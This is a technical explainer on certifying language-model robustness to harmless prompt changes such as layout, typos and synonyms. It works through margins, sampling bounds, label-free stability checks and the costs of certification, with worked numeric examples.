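# Certifying the robustness of a deployed language model without labels, retraining or extra inference passes

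## What a robustness certificate for a language model says

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and computes how it is likely to continue. Companies use such models to sort complaints, screen messages and check claims. The text around the question varies a good deal because somebody adds a space, a programmer edits a template or a customer mistypes a word. A perturbation is a change to a prompt that should leave the right answer the same. A robustness certificate is a proved statement that a property of the model's output holds under a stated class of perturbations, together with the assumptions behind the proof and the probability that the statement is false.

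Here is a school question in a layout from *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026), a paper on the internal geometry of model decisions, with the options in a different order:

```
Question: What do plants need to make food?

Choices:
A: only water
B: only sunlight
C: water and sunlight
D: only air

Answer:
```

And here is the same question with the capitals, dashes and numbered options of a layout that Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, use as an example:

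```
QUESTION- What do plants need to make food?
1.   only water
2.   only sunlight
3.   water and sunlight
4.   only air
ANSWER-
```

Suppose a model picks "water and sunlight" for the first prompt and "only water" for the second. Both prompts have the same content about plants, so the change in layout alone caused the error.

### How far layout moves accuracy

That flip is hypothetical, but the effect is real and appears as soon as anyone scores one model on one task in several layouts. Seleznyov and colleagues tested eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters this way on 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks. Their main measure is the spread, which is the accuracy in the best layout minus the accuracy in the worst. They also ran ten of the tasks on two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. On those ten tasks, the average spread was 19.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B,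 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On single tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points.

Older figures are larger. The one that papers repeat most often, a 76-point difference for LLaMA-2-13B, is a maximum from work by Sclar and colleagues in 2024. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same work found that GPT-3.5 had a maximum spread of 56 points and a median spread of 6.4.

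Measurements from 2026 show that the problem persists, at least in models of modest size. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion parameters with several methods meant to remove the sensitivity, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks. After every method, a gap of 40–57% of performance remained between the best and worst prompts. Their prompts differ in phrasing and structure as well as punctuation, so this is a harsher test than swapping a colon for a dash. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found that random layout changes reduced accuracy by an average of 26.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17.9% for Qwen-3-8B and 16.7% for Olmo-3-7B. They kept only tasks on which perturbations reduced performance by more than one percent, so their averages describe fragile tasks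 rather than typical ones.

Commercial systems differ in how sensitive they are to prompt format. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) gave models 50 calculations about electrical grids. The average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by a factor of 3.1 with the prompt format, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) blame prompt format for most of GPT-5.4's largest deficits against a rule engine on legal tasks, though the engine is their own company's product.

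Researchers still disagree about whether the sensitivity fades as models grow. Seleznyov and colleagues read their results as evidence that scale helps. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that instability does not vanish with scale. In the Llama-2-chat family, for instance, the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion. But the Llama-2 models date from 2023, and GPT-4.1 differs from an open 8-billion-parameter model in far more than size. It seems safe to say that large recent models are steadier on average but still lose several points on particular tasks. An operator can't tell from such an average which prompts are at risk.

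### Scores, answers and margins

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After reading a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. To use the model as a classifier, one compares only the logits of the tokens that name permitted answers and picks the answer with the largest logit.

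Reading the logits removes some instability. Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy varied across layouts by ±0.32 (two standard deviations) when the model wrote out its answer, but by only ±0.03 when they ranked the permitted answers by probability. Scoring may explain some of the difference. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examines 140,000 generated answers from four models and traces much of the accuracy gap between formats to answers that the scoring program could not parse.

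Write $z_j$ for the logit of answer $j$, $a$ for the model's own top answer and $y$ for the correct one. The two margins are then

$$\text{predicted-label margin} = z_a - \max_{j \neq a} z_j, \qquad \text{true-label margin} = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j .$$

Only the true-label margin requires somebody to know the right answer. With invented logits for the question about plants:

| | only water | only sunlight | water and sunlight | only air | Predicted-label margin | True-label margin |
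|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, first layout | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model 1, second layout | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Model 2, both layouts | 3.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

The true-label and predicted-label margins are equal whenever the model is right. When it is wrong, the true-label margin is negative, but the predicted-label margin can be arbitrarily large. Model 2, for example, is stable across the two layouts but wrong in both. Stability means only that the model gives the same answer to the perturbed prompt as to the original, whereas correctness under perturbation requires the answer to the perturbed prompt to be right.

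The predicted-label margin is positive in the second row too, because it is defined so that it can never be negative. Detecting the flip requires checking whether the original answer, "water and sunlight", still leads, and it does not (3.2 against 3.6). Margins matter for certification because they show how far the logits can move without changing the answer. With a margin of 0.8, the answer stays the same as long as every logit moves by less than 0.4. Here the logit for "water and sunlight" fell by 0.9 and its rival rose by 0.3, so a lead of 0.8 became a deficit of 0.4.

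### Proofs, scores and failed attacks

The formal definition comes from work on image classifiers. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a model $F$ as locally robust at an input $x$ if every input $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ receives the same answer, $F(x') = F(x)$. For prompts, a set of permitted changes can replace the distance. This defines stability, since it doesn't involve the correct answer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, includes the true label in its definition, which makes it a definition of correctness under perturbation. Papers use the word "robust" for both properties, but a method without labels can check only stability.

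A certifier takes a model and an input and returns yes or no. It is sound if a yes always means that the model is robust at that input. A no can mean either that a harmful perturbation exists or that the proof was too weak to rule one out. Complete certifiers, which decide every case, exist for small networks, but the problem is NP-complete and they have not scaled to modern ones.

Unlike a certificate, a benchmark score covers only the layouts tested. An accuracy of 95% in ten layouts is an average over the prompts and layouts in the test, and accuracy may be lower in an eleventh. An attack, meaning a deliberate search for a perturbation that breaks the answer, is more targeted evidence, but it may fail only because the search was poor. If an attack breaks 20 of 100 prompts and a sound certifier certifies 30, then between 30 and 80 of the prompts are robust. Improving the attack or the proofs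 can only narrow this range, by lowering the upper bound or raising the lower one respectively.

So far the guarantee has been worst-case, covering every change in the stated set. Many certificates for language models instead cover random perturbations drawn from a stated distribution, and tolerate some failures. The failure ratio $\phi$ is the share of random perturbations on which a certified prompt may fail. If the proof rests on a sample, the certificate also has an error level $\psi$, the probability that the sample was misleading and the guarantee is false. Zhou and colleagues use $\phi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.05$, so up to a tenth of perturbations may break a certified prompt without making the certificate false. Lowering $\psi$ makes a misleading sample less likely but does not reduce the share of failures allowed.

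### One prompt or a population

An example-level guarantee covers perturbed versions of one prompt. A population-level guarantee covers the average over prompts drawn from a stated distribution. For example, it might guarantee that at least 80% of perturbed prompts from a given help desk get the same answer as the originals, without identifying which ones don't. A hospital deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs an example-level guarantee, but an average is enough for a buyer comparing two models.

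Mangal and colleagues distinguish certification during training, certification of a finished model on test data, and certification at run time, where the system declines to answer if the check fails. The first is no longer possible for a model already in use. A certifier that runs before deployment can take hours, but it can use only prompts collected in advance, so anything it establishes about future prompts is a population-level claim. Run-time certification can cover the prompt at hand, and a refusal is useful because the operator can pass the case to a person. However, the check must require little enough computation to repeat for every prompt.

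The example-level certificates of Zhou and colleagues also require the unperturbed prompt, and a prompt that reaches a deployed system may already contain a typo. Their population-level guarantee avoids this problem but assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### The four requirements

Zhou and colleagues ask whether robustness can be certified at both levels without retraining the model and "without accessing ground truth responses and additional inference runs". This sets four requirements, and researchers who claim to meet them do not always mean the same thing by them.

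A method is *post-hoc* if it works on a finished model without changing its weights. It may read the logits, or the weights if the operator has access to them, though users of closed commercial models often don't. The method may also correct the model's output, but the certificate then applies to the corrected model.

A method is *training-free* if it leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and trains no new ones by gradient descent. This excludes training for robustness and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additional matrices. A correction computed once, by a formula, from recorded outputs is a borderline case. It counts as training-free here, although Zhou and colleagues describe their own such correction as a simple form of fine-tuning.

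*Label-free* means that nobody supplies correct answers at any stage, including calibration, though the model's own answers may be used. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which covers 50 open models, uses a label-free measure called output consistency, the share of inputs that receive identical predictions across templates. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) check whether a model's confidence score stays the same under equivalent prompts, regardless of whether the answer was right. The spread in accuracy needs labels, and it can miss instability altogether. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong in each of two layouts, but a different 20 each time, the spread is zero even though 40 answers have switched between right and wrong.

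*No extra passes* means that the deployed network runs only once on each prompt, and this run is called a forward pass. Averaging predictions over $N$ layouts, a common way to reduce sensitivity, takes $N$ passes per prompt, as do methods that judge an answer by perturbing its prompt. Randomized smoothing, the best-known way to obtain a certificate, also runs the network on many altered copies of each prompt.

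### Calibration passes and per-prompt passes

A claim of "no extra inference" is ambiguous unless we know whether it includes calibration passes. These run once, before deployment, on a set of collected prompts, while per-prompt passes run again for every new prompt. When Zhou and colleagues write that their method "adds no overhead beyond a single pass", they are counting only the computation used to answer a prompt. Before deployment, they sampled 200 prompts per task and 200 perturbations of each, which makes 40,000 perturbed prompts for each type of perturbation. They used half to fit the correction and the rest for testing and certification. That is a lot of computation for one task, but it does not grow with use. By contrast, a method that runs 50 perturbed copies of every prompt needs 50 million extra passes for a million prompts.

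Calibration has its own weakness, because its measurements must still hold later, and both the prompts and the model may change. Simpson and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of insurance cases rise from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and test program and no new version number. Even though accuracy improved, any statistics measured in March would have described a system that customers could no longer use.

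### Three bounds

Sampling-based certificates use a finite number of runs to support a claim about untested perturbations. Hoeffding's inequality makes this possible for an average, using only the range of the values. If $n$ independent measurements each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Here, each measurement is 1 if the model's answer stays the same under a random perturbation and 0 if it changes, so the true average is the stability rate. With $n = 50$ and an error level of 5%, $t \approx 0.173$. If all 50 perturbations leave the answer unchanged, the true stability rate is therefore at least 82.7%, with 95% confidence.

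That is a weak conclusion from a perfect record. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter because it uses the fact that the data are counts of successes and failures. It is the lowest success rate $p$ at which a result this good would still occur with 5% probability. For 50 successes in 50 trials, solving $p^{50} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.942$, so the same runs now establish a success rate of at least 94.2%. One failure among the 50 reduces the bound to 90.9%, and a lower bound of 99% takes 299 successes in a row. The same method can also give an upper bound on the success rate. Simpson and colleagues ran 70 trials of Claude Opus 4.6 on cases it kept failing, and because it failed all 70, they could put its chance of success at no more than 4.19% per trial.

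Both bounds require independent random draws from the stated distribution, so fifty layouts that an engineer picked by hand do not qualify. The same calculation applies whether the trials come from one prompt or many. Fifty perturbations of one prompt support an example-level guarantee, which requires 50 extra passes for that prompt. For a population-level guarantee, the operator can perturb each of 50 randomly drawn prompts once and needs to run those passes only once.

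Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity strays far from its mean $\mu$. If its variance is $\sigma^2$, the probability of a deviation of $t$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/t^2$, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the first row of the table, "water and sunlight" leads by 0.8. Suppose that random layouts reduce this lead by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean lead is then 0.7, and the answer can change only if the lead falls at least 0.7 below that mean. The probability of this is at most $0.04/0.49$, or 8.2%, so the prompt certifies at $\phi = 0.1$. The layout in the second row, which turned the lead into a deficit, would be one of the failures that the certificate allows. If the deviations followed a bell curve, the true probability would be about 0.02%. Chebyshev's bound is much looser because it assumes nothing about their shape.

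This calculation used the prompt's margin, a mean and a variance, but no perturbed copies of the prompt. For a prompt that arrives after deployment, though, the mean and variance can come only from calibration prompts or from an analysis of the network's weights, since no perturbed copies of that prompt are run.

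## Stating a claim that can be checked without labels

Suppose a company records how its model sorts 1,000 customer messages into complaints and enquiries, but nobody marks the right answers. The records are consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, because the right answers could match the model's output on every message, on none, or on any number in between. A procedure that reads only the messages and outputs returns the same figure in all these cases, so it can't guarantee an accuracy above zero.

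Stability escapes this problem, because checking it only means comparing two outputs.

Unlabelled data can prove only an upper bound on accuracy. If a perturbation doesn't change the correct answer but the model's answer changes, at least one of the model's two answers is wrong. With a stability rate of 90%, the average of the accuracies before and after perturbation is therefore at most 95%. An unchanged answer may be right both times or wrong both times, so it proves nothing about accuracy.

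### Old labels and new prompts

Most companies have some labels from earlier testing, but these may not be enough to determine accuracy on new prompts. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that holds for an arbitrary classifier. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new prompts, an operator can determine accuracy on the new prompts only if assumptions about how the data changed leave a single possibility for how likely each answer is to be right, given the prompt.

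Their example uses bell curves, but invented percentages can illustrate the same point. In the old data, half the messages are complaints and half are enquiries. The word "refund" appears in 90% of complaints and 30% of enquiries. The model answers "complaint" whenever the word appears and "enquiry" otherwise, so it is right 80% of the time. In the new data, 84% of messages contain "refund". Complaints may now make up 90% of messages, while the wording of each type has not changed. This is called label shift, and the model's accuracy would be 88%. Alternatively, customers may just mention refunds more often, while 75% of messages with the word are still complaints and 87.5% of those without it are still enquiries. This is called covariate shift, and the accuracy would be 77%. The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, so no method can estimate the accuracy correctly in both.

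### Two definitions of certified robustness

A single paper may use "robust" for both stability and correctness. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies text classifiers against the replacement of words by synonyms. The guarantee in its abstract is about stability, since no substitution can alter the prediction, and its attacker likewise succeeds by changing the prediction. But its formal definition requires $y = f(X) = f(X')$ for every permitted rewording $X'$ of the text $X$, where $y$ is the true label, so a model that is wrong about $X$ cannot count as robust at $X$.

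The proof doesn't need the label. Ye and colleagues' method uses the share of randomly reworded copies of a text that receive each answer, and their theorem limits how far any synonym substitution can move that share. The limit is the same for every answer. The method certifies a text if the share for the label $y$ exceeds the share for every other answer by more than twice the limit. If the model's top answer replaces $y$, the same inequality certifies that no synonym substitution changes that answer.

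The two versions differ only on texts that the model gets wrong. The version with the label never certifies these, while the version without it sometimes does. For one small network on film reviews, Ye and colleagues report 88.09% accuracy and 81.16% certified accuracy (the share of reviews both right and certified). The model is wrong on the remaining 11.91%, and any number of those answers might be certifiably stable. An operator without labels would therefore certify between 81.16% and 93.07% of the reviews and could not tell which of the certified answers were wrong.

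*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as an unchanged prediction, but its certification routine takes a label $y$ as input and checks whether $y$ remains the top answer. The routine has already computed the model's majority answer, so using that answer as $y$ removes the need for a label. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the top answer stays the same and uses labels only to report certified accuracy. But Zhou and colleagues write that certificates based on margins typically need the true label when there are more than two possible answers.

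Certified wrong answers also occur in practice. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to a model's internal reasoning along several paths and compares the final answers. Across five models and three benchmarks, it reports error rates of 40–70% where the paths mostly disagreed and generally below 15% where all of them agreed. Agreement clearly helps identify correct answers, but an error rate of even 10% among unanimous answers would be far too high for many uses.

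### From stability to correctness

A stability claim becomes a correctness claim once somebody supplies the model's accuracy on unperturbed prompts. Call this clean accuracy $A$ and the stability rate $S$. If the model was right about the original prompt and gives the same answer to the perturbed one, it is still right, because a perturbation leaves the right answer alone. So

$$\text{correctness under perturbation} \;\geq\; \Pr(\text{right before and unchanged after}) \;\geq\; A + S - 1 .$$

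If a model has 90% accuracy and 95% stability, then out of 100 prompts, 10 get wrong answers at first and 5 get different answers after perturbation. Even if these two groups don't overlap, the other 85 prompts get correct answers that stay the same, so accuracy under perturbation is at least 85%.

Without more information, this is the best possible bound, because all five changes may turn right answers into wrong ones. If all five instead correct wrong answers, accuracy rises to 95%. The results in *NoisyCoconut* suggest that accuracy in real cases is above the minimum, because the unstable answers there were disproportionately wrong. However, *NoisyCoconut* adds noise to the reasoning, not to the prompt.

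The bound also holds for worst-case perturbations. In that case, $S$ is the share of prompts whose answer stays the same under every perturbation in the set, and the bound applies to the share that the model answers correctly under every perturbation.

An operator who acts only on certified prompts needs another calculation, because the model's errors may all lie among them. If a share $q$ of prompts certifies as stable, the model's original answers are right on at least $1 - (1-A)/q$ of those. With 90% accuracy, this lower bound is 80% if half the prompts are certified and zero if a tenth are.

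The accuracy figure requires labels, but a small sample used once is enough. Suppose a person checks the model's answers to 500 randomly drawn prompts and finds 480 right. At an error level of 2.5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a clean accuracy of at least 93.9%. If the operator has also established a stability rate of at least 95% at the same error level, then correctness under perturbation is at least 88.9%. This conclusion can be false only if at least one of the two bounds is false. The probability of that is at most 5%, the sum of the two error levels, even if the samples overlap.

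For random perturbations, the operator can use the same 500 labels more directly. A perturbation doesn't change the right answer, so each prompt's label also applies to a perturbed copy. The operator can perturb each labelled prompt once, count the model's right answers and apply Clopper–Pearson to that count, with nothing to subtract. Worst-case claims still need the addition bound, because no sample of perturbations can show that all of them are harmless. The bound also helps when the accuracy figure comes from somebody else's test, provided that the test prompts came from the distribution the operator cares about.

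### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Labels cost money, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The model's own confidence requires the least extra computation, because a single run already provides it. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold on old, labelled data so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. If the model was right on 90% of the old examples, the threshold is the value that 90% of them exceed. If only 82% of the new, unlabelled examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 82%. On image and language benchmarks, this method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods. However, it needs labels for the old data and assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way on the new data.

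Confident errors do the most harm, and Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, point out that a model's confidence fails to reveal them. They instead measure how unlikely a language model's answer is according to a second model. This needs no labels, but it adds one forward pass of the second model for every prompt, which an operator trying to avoid extra computation may not want.

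*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) had already used agreement between classifiers to estimate their accuracy. It assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, added logical constraints between categories, and came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets. How well such a method works depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose two equally accurate models choose between two answers and make independent errors. If both are 90% accurate, they agree 82% of the time (81% both right, 1% both wrong), so an observed agreement of 82% points to an accuracy of 90%. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and the agreement rate can't be used to estimate accuracy.

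For language models, the independence assumption looks badly wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those questions. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so better models may make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between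 human forecasters.

*Agreement-on-the-line* estimates a model's accuracy on new data from how often pairs of models agree, without assuming that their errors are independent. For many kinds of data, a model's accuracy on new data is a linear function of its accuracy on old data, and the agreement between pairs of models follows the same line. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to convert a known accuracy on old data into an estimate for new data. If the line is "new = 0.9 × old − 0.05", a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should have 76% on the new. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that accuracies do not follow a line on some data sets, including the question-answering set SearchQA. Without labels for the new data, an operator can't check whether accuracies on it follow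 a line.

Other methods use signals from inside the network. *Circe* (2026) compares such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing gives 50%). On four benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three label-free methods all scored above 55%. Two classifiers trained with labels scored between 45.8% and 57.5%, even though one of them was trained on questions from one of the benchmarks. Such signals can help decide which answers a person should check first, but they do not measure how many answers are right.

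Prediction-powered inference comes closest to a certificate, because it uses a few labels to measure how wrong its substitute is. Another language model, the judge, marks a large number of answers as right or wrong, and people mark a small sample of $m$ answers as well. The accuracy estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share that the judge marks as right in the large set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the person's marks (1 or 0) for answer $j$ in the small one. Suppose the judge approves 92% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others it approves 186 and people approve 174, so it is too generous by 6 points and the estimate is 86%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, if both samples come from the same distribution, and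 gives its variance. If the judge and the people disagree on 16 of the 200 answers, the standard error is 2.0 points, against 2.4 for the 200 human marks alone. If they disagree on more than about 12% of answers, the judge makes the estimate worse.

Turning this estimate into a certificate requires an error level that holds for the sample at hand. The usual interval would subtract about 3 points here, but it relies on a bell-curve approximation that becomes exact only as the samples grow. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such approximation, but it subtracts 17 points when applied to the 200 differences at an error level of 5%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get more accurate estimates from few labels by setting bounds on how often the judge can plausibly be wrong. They report a mean squared error up to roughly 30% below that of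 the strongest alternative. Mean squared error is an average over many estimates, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular estimate is too high.

### Which changes the claim covers

A stability claim can be checked without knowing the right answers, but it must list the permitted changes, and someone has to judge that those changes are harmless. The main options for this list have different flaws.

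| Class of changes | Harmless change that it leaves out | Harmful change that it may let in |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a table | a new layout | a synonym that doesn't fit the context |
| Any replacement of one word | an inserted word | "good" becomes "bad" |
| Any edit of one character | a new layout | "now" becomes "not" |
| A ball in embedding space | an inserted space that shifts later tokens | an opposite with a similar vector |
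| Random layouts and typos | a synonym | a typo that forms another word |

Worst-case sets get large quickly. Ye and colleagues allow every word in a text to change at once, so a 50-word text with four synonyms per word has $5^{50}$ versions, or about $10^{35}$, too many to test one by one. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters. With 96 available characters, a 100-character prompt has roughly 19,000 neighbours at distance one.

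The set of texts a claim covers can also be too wide. Wang and colleagues define their certified radius as a number of words, and it covers every text made by replacing up to that many. Their average radius on short film reviews is 1.58. Taken literally, a radius of 1 for "the film was good" means the model gives the same answer for "the film was bad", which would be a defect. Their method draws its replacements mainly from a dictionary of synonyms, so a reader probably wants a narrower claim than the definition makes. They also have a language model cut each text down to its most informative words first, and the radius applies to the shortened text.

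With random perturbations, the operator has to state which changes are possible and how often each occurs. Zhou and colleagues use random layouts and, separately, keyboard typos, markup wrapped around the text and zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen. These suit a help desk better than a worst-case set, because customers don't choose their typos to defeat the model. However, the stated frequencies may not match those in use. Suppose a certificate covers 100 equally likely layouts with a failure ratio of 0.1, and the model fails on ten of them. If one customer's software always uses one of those ten, that customer gets a wrong or altered answer every time, even though the certificate is true. The operator can still get a rough bound, because if no layout is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the stated distribution, the failure ratio in use is at most $k\phi$. With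 $\phi = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, up to 30% of perturbed prompts may fail.

### Why a ball in embedding space may contain no other text

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Distances between embeddings are convenient for proofs because they vary continuously. A certificate might guarantee that the answer stays the same as long as the embeddings of the whole prompt move by less than a radius $r$. But a vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so almost every point within that radius corresponds to no text.

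If "good" lies at (1.0, 0.5) and its nearest neighbour, "great", at (1.3, 0.9), the distance between them is 0.5. If no token in the prompt has a closer neighbour than this, a radius of 0.3 contains only the original text, so the certificate is correct but covers no replacements. A radius of 1.2 allows up to five replacements at distance 0.5, since $k$ of them give a total distance of $0.5\sqrt{k}$. But it also allows replacing a word with its opposite if the two lie within 1.2 of each other. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts and get similar vectors, which is why Ye and colleagues first process their word vectors to push opposites apart.

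Harmless changes can lie far outside the ball. Adding one token at the start of a prompt shifts every later token by one position, so a position-by-position comparison matches each word with a different word. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure movement between positions separately from changes in the embeddings. For synonyms, they rank each word's alternatives by similarity and express the radius as a sum of ranks. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text then means that every word may change to any of its four closest synonyms, which a person can check against a thesaurus. For a plain ball, an operator can compute the distance of each change that matters, such as a known typo or template edit, and count how many fall inside the certified radius.

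### Checking that the right answer survives

Layout changes and invisible characters are nearly always harmless, unless the task is to count characters or interpret indented code. When the layout changes, though, the stability check has to compare the options that the tokens stand for rather than the tokens themselves. In the question about plants, "water and sunlight" is option C in one layout and option 3 in the other, so a program that compared tokens would report a change even if the model chose the same answer both times.

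Synonyms need more care. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful", which is changed to "polite". A polite response may not be a thoughtful one, and a reader could reasonably rate the second review lower. The usual safeguard is to discard rewordings that another model scores below a similarity threshold, but results in *Text-CRS* suggest that this is not enough. *Text-CRS* reports that ChatGPT judged 73% of the rewordings that had passed a similarity filter and fooled a classifier to be similar in meaning to the originals. This was an early version of ChatGPT, from March 2023, and similar texts can still have different right answers, so the figure is only a warning. The filter also becomes part of the claim. If it discards the rewordings on which the model fails, the certificate doesn't cover them, so the operator should fix the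 threshold before looking at the model's answers.

People can do this check without labelling anything. They see the original and the perturbed prompt and say whether the right answer could differ, which is often easier than giving the answer. If they find no problem in 299 randomly drawn pairs, at least 99% of the perturbations are valid, with 95% confidence. This validity rate $V$ then enters the addition bound as a third term:

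$$\text{correctness under perturbation} \;\geq\; A + S + V - 2 .$$

With 90% accuracy and 95% stability, the guarantee is 85%. Including 99% validity lowers it to 84%, and the error level of the validity check adds to the other two error levels.

Such a sample is not enough for a worst-case claim, because an attacker will look for the rare pair that the reviewers did not see. Someone can check every entry in a synonym table, but a pair that passes on its own may fail in a particular sentence, and several small shifts in meaning can add up. Limiting how many words may change at once keeps the total shift small and makes the proof easier, but covers fewer of the texts that users might write.

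## Certifying a prompt by running perturbed copies

Once an operator has listed the permitted changes to a prompt, the most direct way to certify it is to make some of those changes and check whether the answer stays the same. This works on any finished model, without labels or training, and it certifies the model that customers use. The only requirement it doesn't meet is avoiding extra inference passes, so it is the baseline for methods that try to avoid them.

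### Counting unchanged answers

Before starting, the operator chooses a distribution of perturbations, a failure ratio $\phi$, an error level $\psi$ and a number of copies $n$. The model answers the original prompt and then $n$ independently perturbed copies of it. The prompt certifies if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its stability rate is at least $1-\phi$. If no answer changes, the bound equals $\psi^{1/n}$, so the number of copies must satisfy

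$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln \psi}{\ln (1-\phi)} .$$

With $\phi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 0.05$, the values that Zhou and colleagues use, 29 copies are enough. If all 29 answers stay the same, the stability rate is at least 90.2%, with 95% confidence. With 28 copies the bound would be 89.9%, just short of the target. Stricter targets need far more copies, even if no answer ever changes:

| Failure ratio | Error level 5% | Error level 1% | Error level 0.1% |
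|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

The number of copies needed grows slowly with the required confidence. Reducing the error level from 5% to 0.1% only a little more than doubles it, but reducing the failure ratio by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many copies.

These are minimum sizes, and a prompt that meets the target can still fail the test by chance. If 5% of perturbations change the answer, the prompt is well within a 10% failure ratio, but the chance that all 29 answers stay unchanged is only 23%. A test with 100 copies allows up to four changed answers, which raises the chance of passing to 44%. Certifying most prompts of this kind takes a few hundred copies.

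The operator can save computation by stopping a 29-copy test at the first changed answer, because the prompt can no longer pass. But starting again with 29 new copies isn't allowed, because a prompt whose answer changes under slightly more than 10% of perturbations has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten.

An operator who skips this arithmetic may set a test that no prompt can pass. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) tested models that read synthetic hospital notes and decide whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as a treatment. Andrew used 30 notes for one model and 20 for another, and made 100 copies of each note with one or two small edits, such as an abbreviation, a scanning error, an extra word or a synonym. A note was certified only if both the answer and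 the evidence behind it were stable. The bound on the stability of each had to reach $1-\alpha$ at an error level of $\alpha/2$, so $\alpha$ set both the failure ratio and the error level.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, 72 copies with unchanged answers would be enough. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound must reach 99%, but 100 unchanged answers out of 100 give only 94.8%, and no sample smaller than 528 can pass. Andrew lists an unattainable certification threshold among the study's failures.

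The same study shows that an answer can change without any perturbation. Two runs of one language model on the same 1,000 notes, with the same settings and random sampling turned off, answered 700 and 694 of them. Direct sampling also counts such changes as failures. That seems right for a customer, who sees a different answer either way, but the operator shouldn't attribute all failures to typos.

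### Estimating failures too rare to count

Counting ignores how close each answer came to changing. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) accounts for this by recording the model's confidence in the runner-up answer for each perturbed copy, fitting a bell curve to these values and calculating how often the runner-up would win. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) adapts the method from image classifiers to text.

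Suppose the runner-up's confidence averages 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the answer changes when it passes 50%. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, and if confidence follows a bell curve, it exceeds the threshold about once in 11,000 cases. Certifying such a low failure rate by counting would take about 34,000 unchanged answers, whereas RoMA uses at most 1,000 copies per sentence. But the result depends almost entirely on the bell curve assumption. Without it, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 7.1%.

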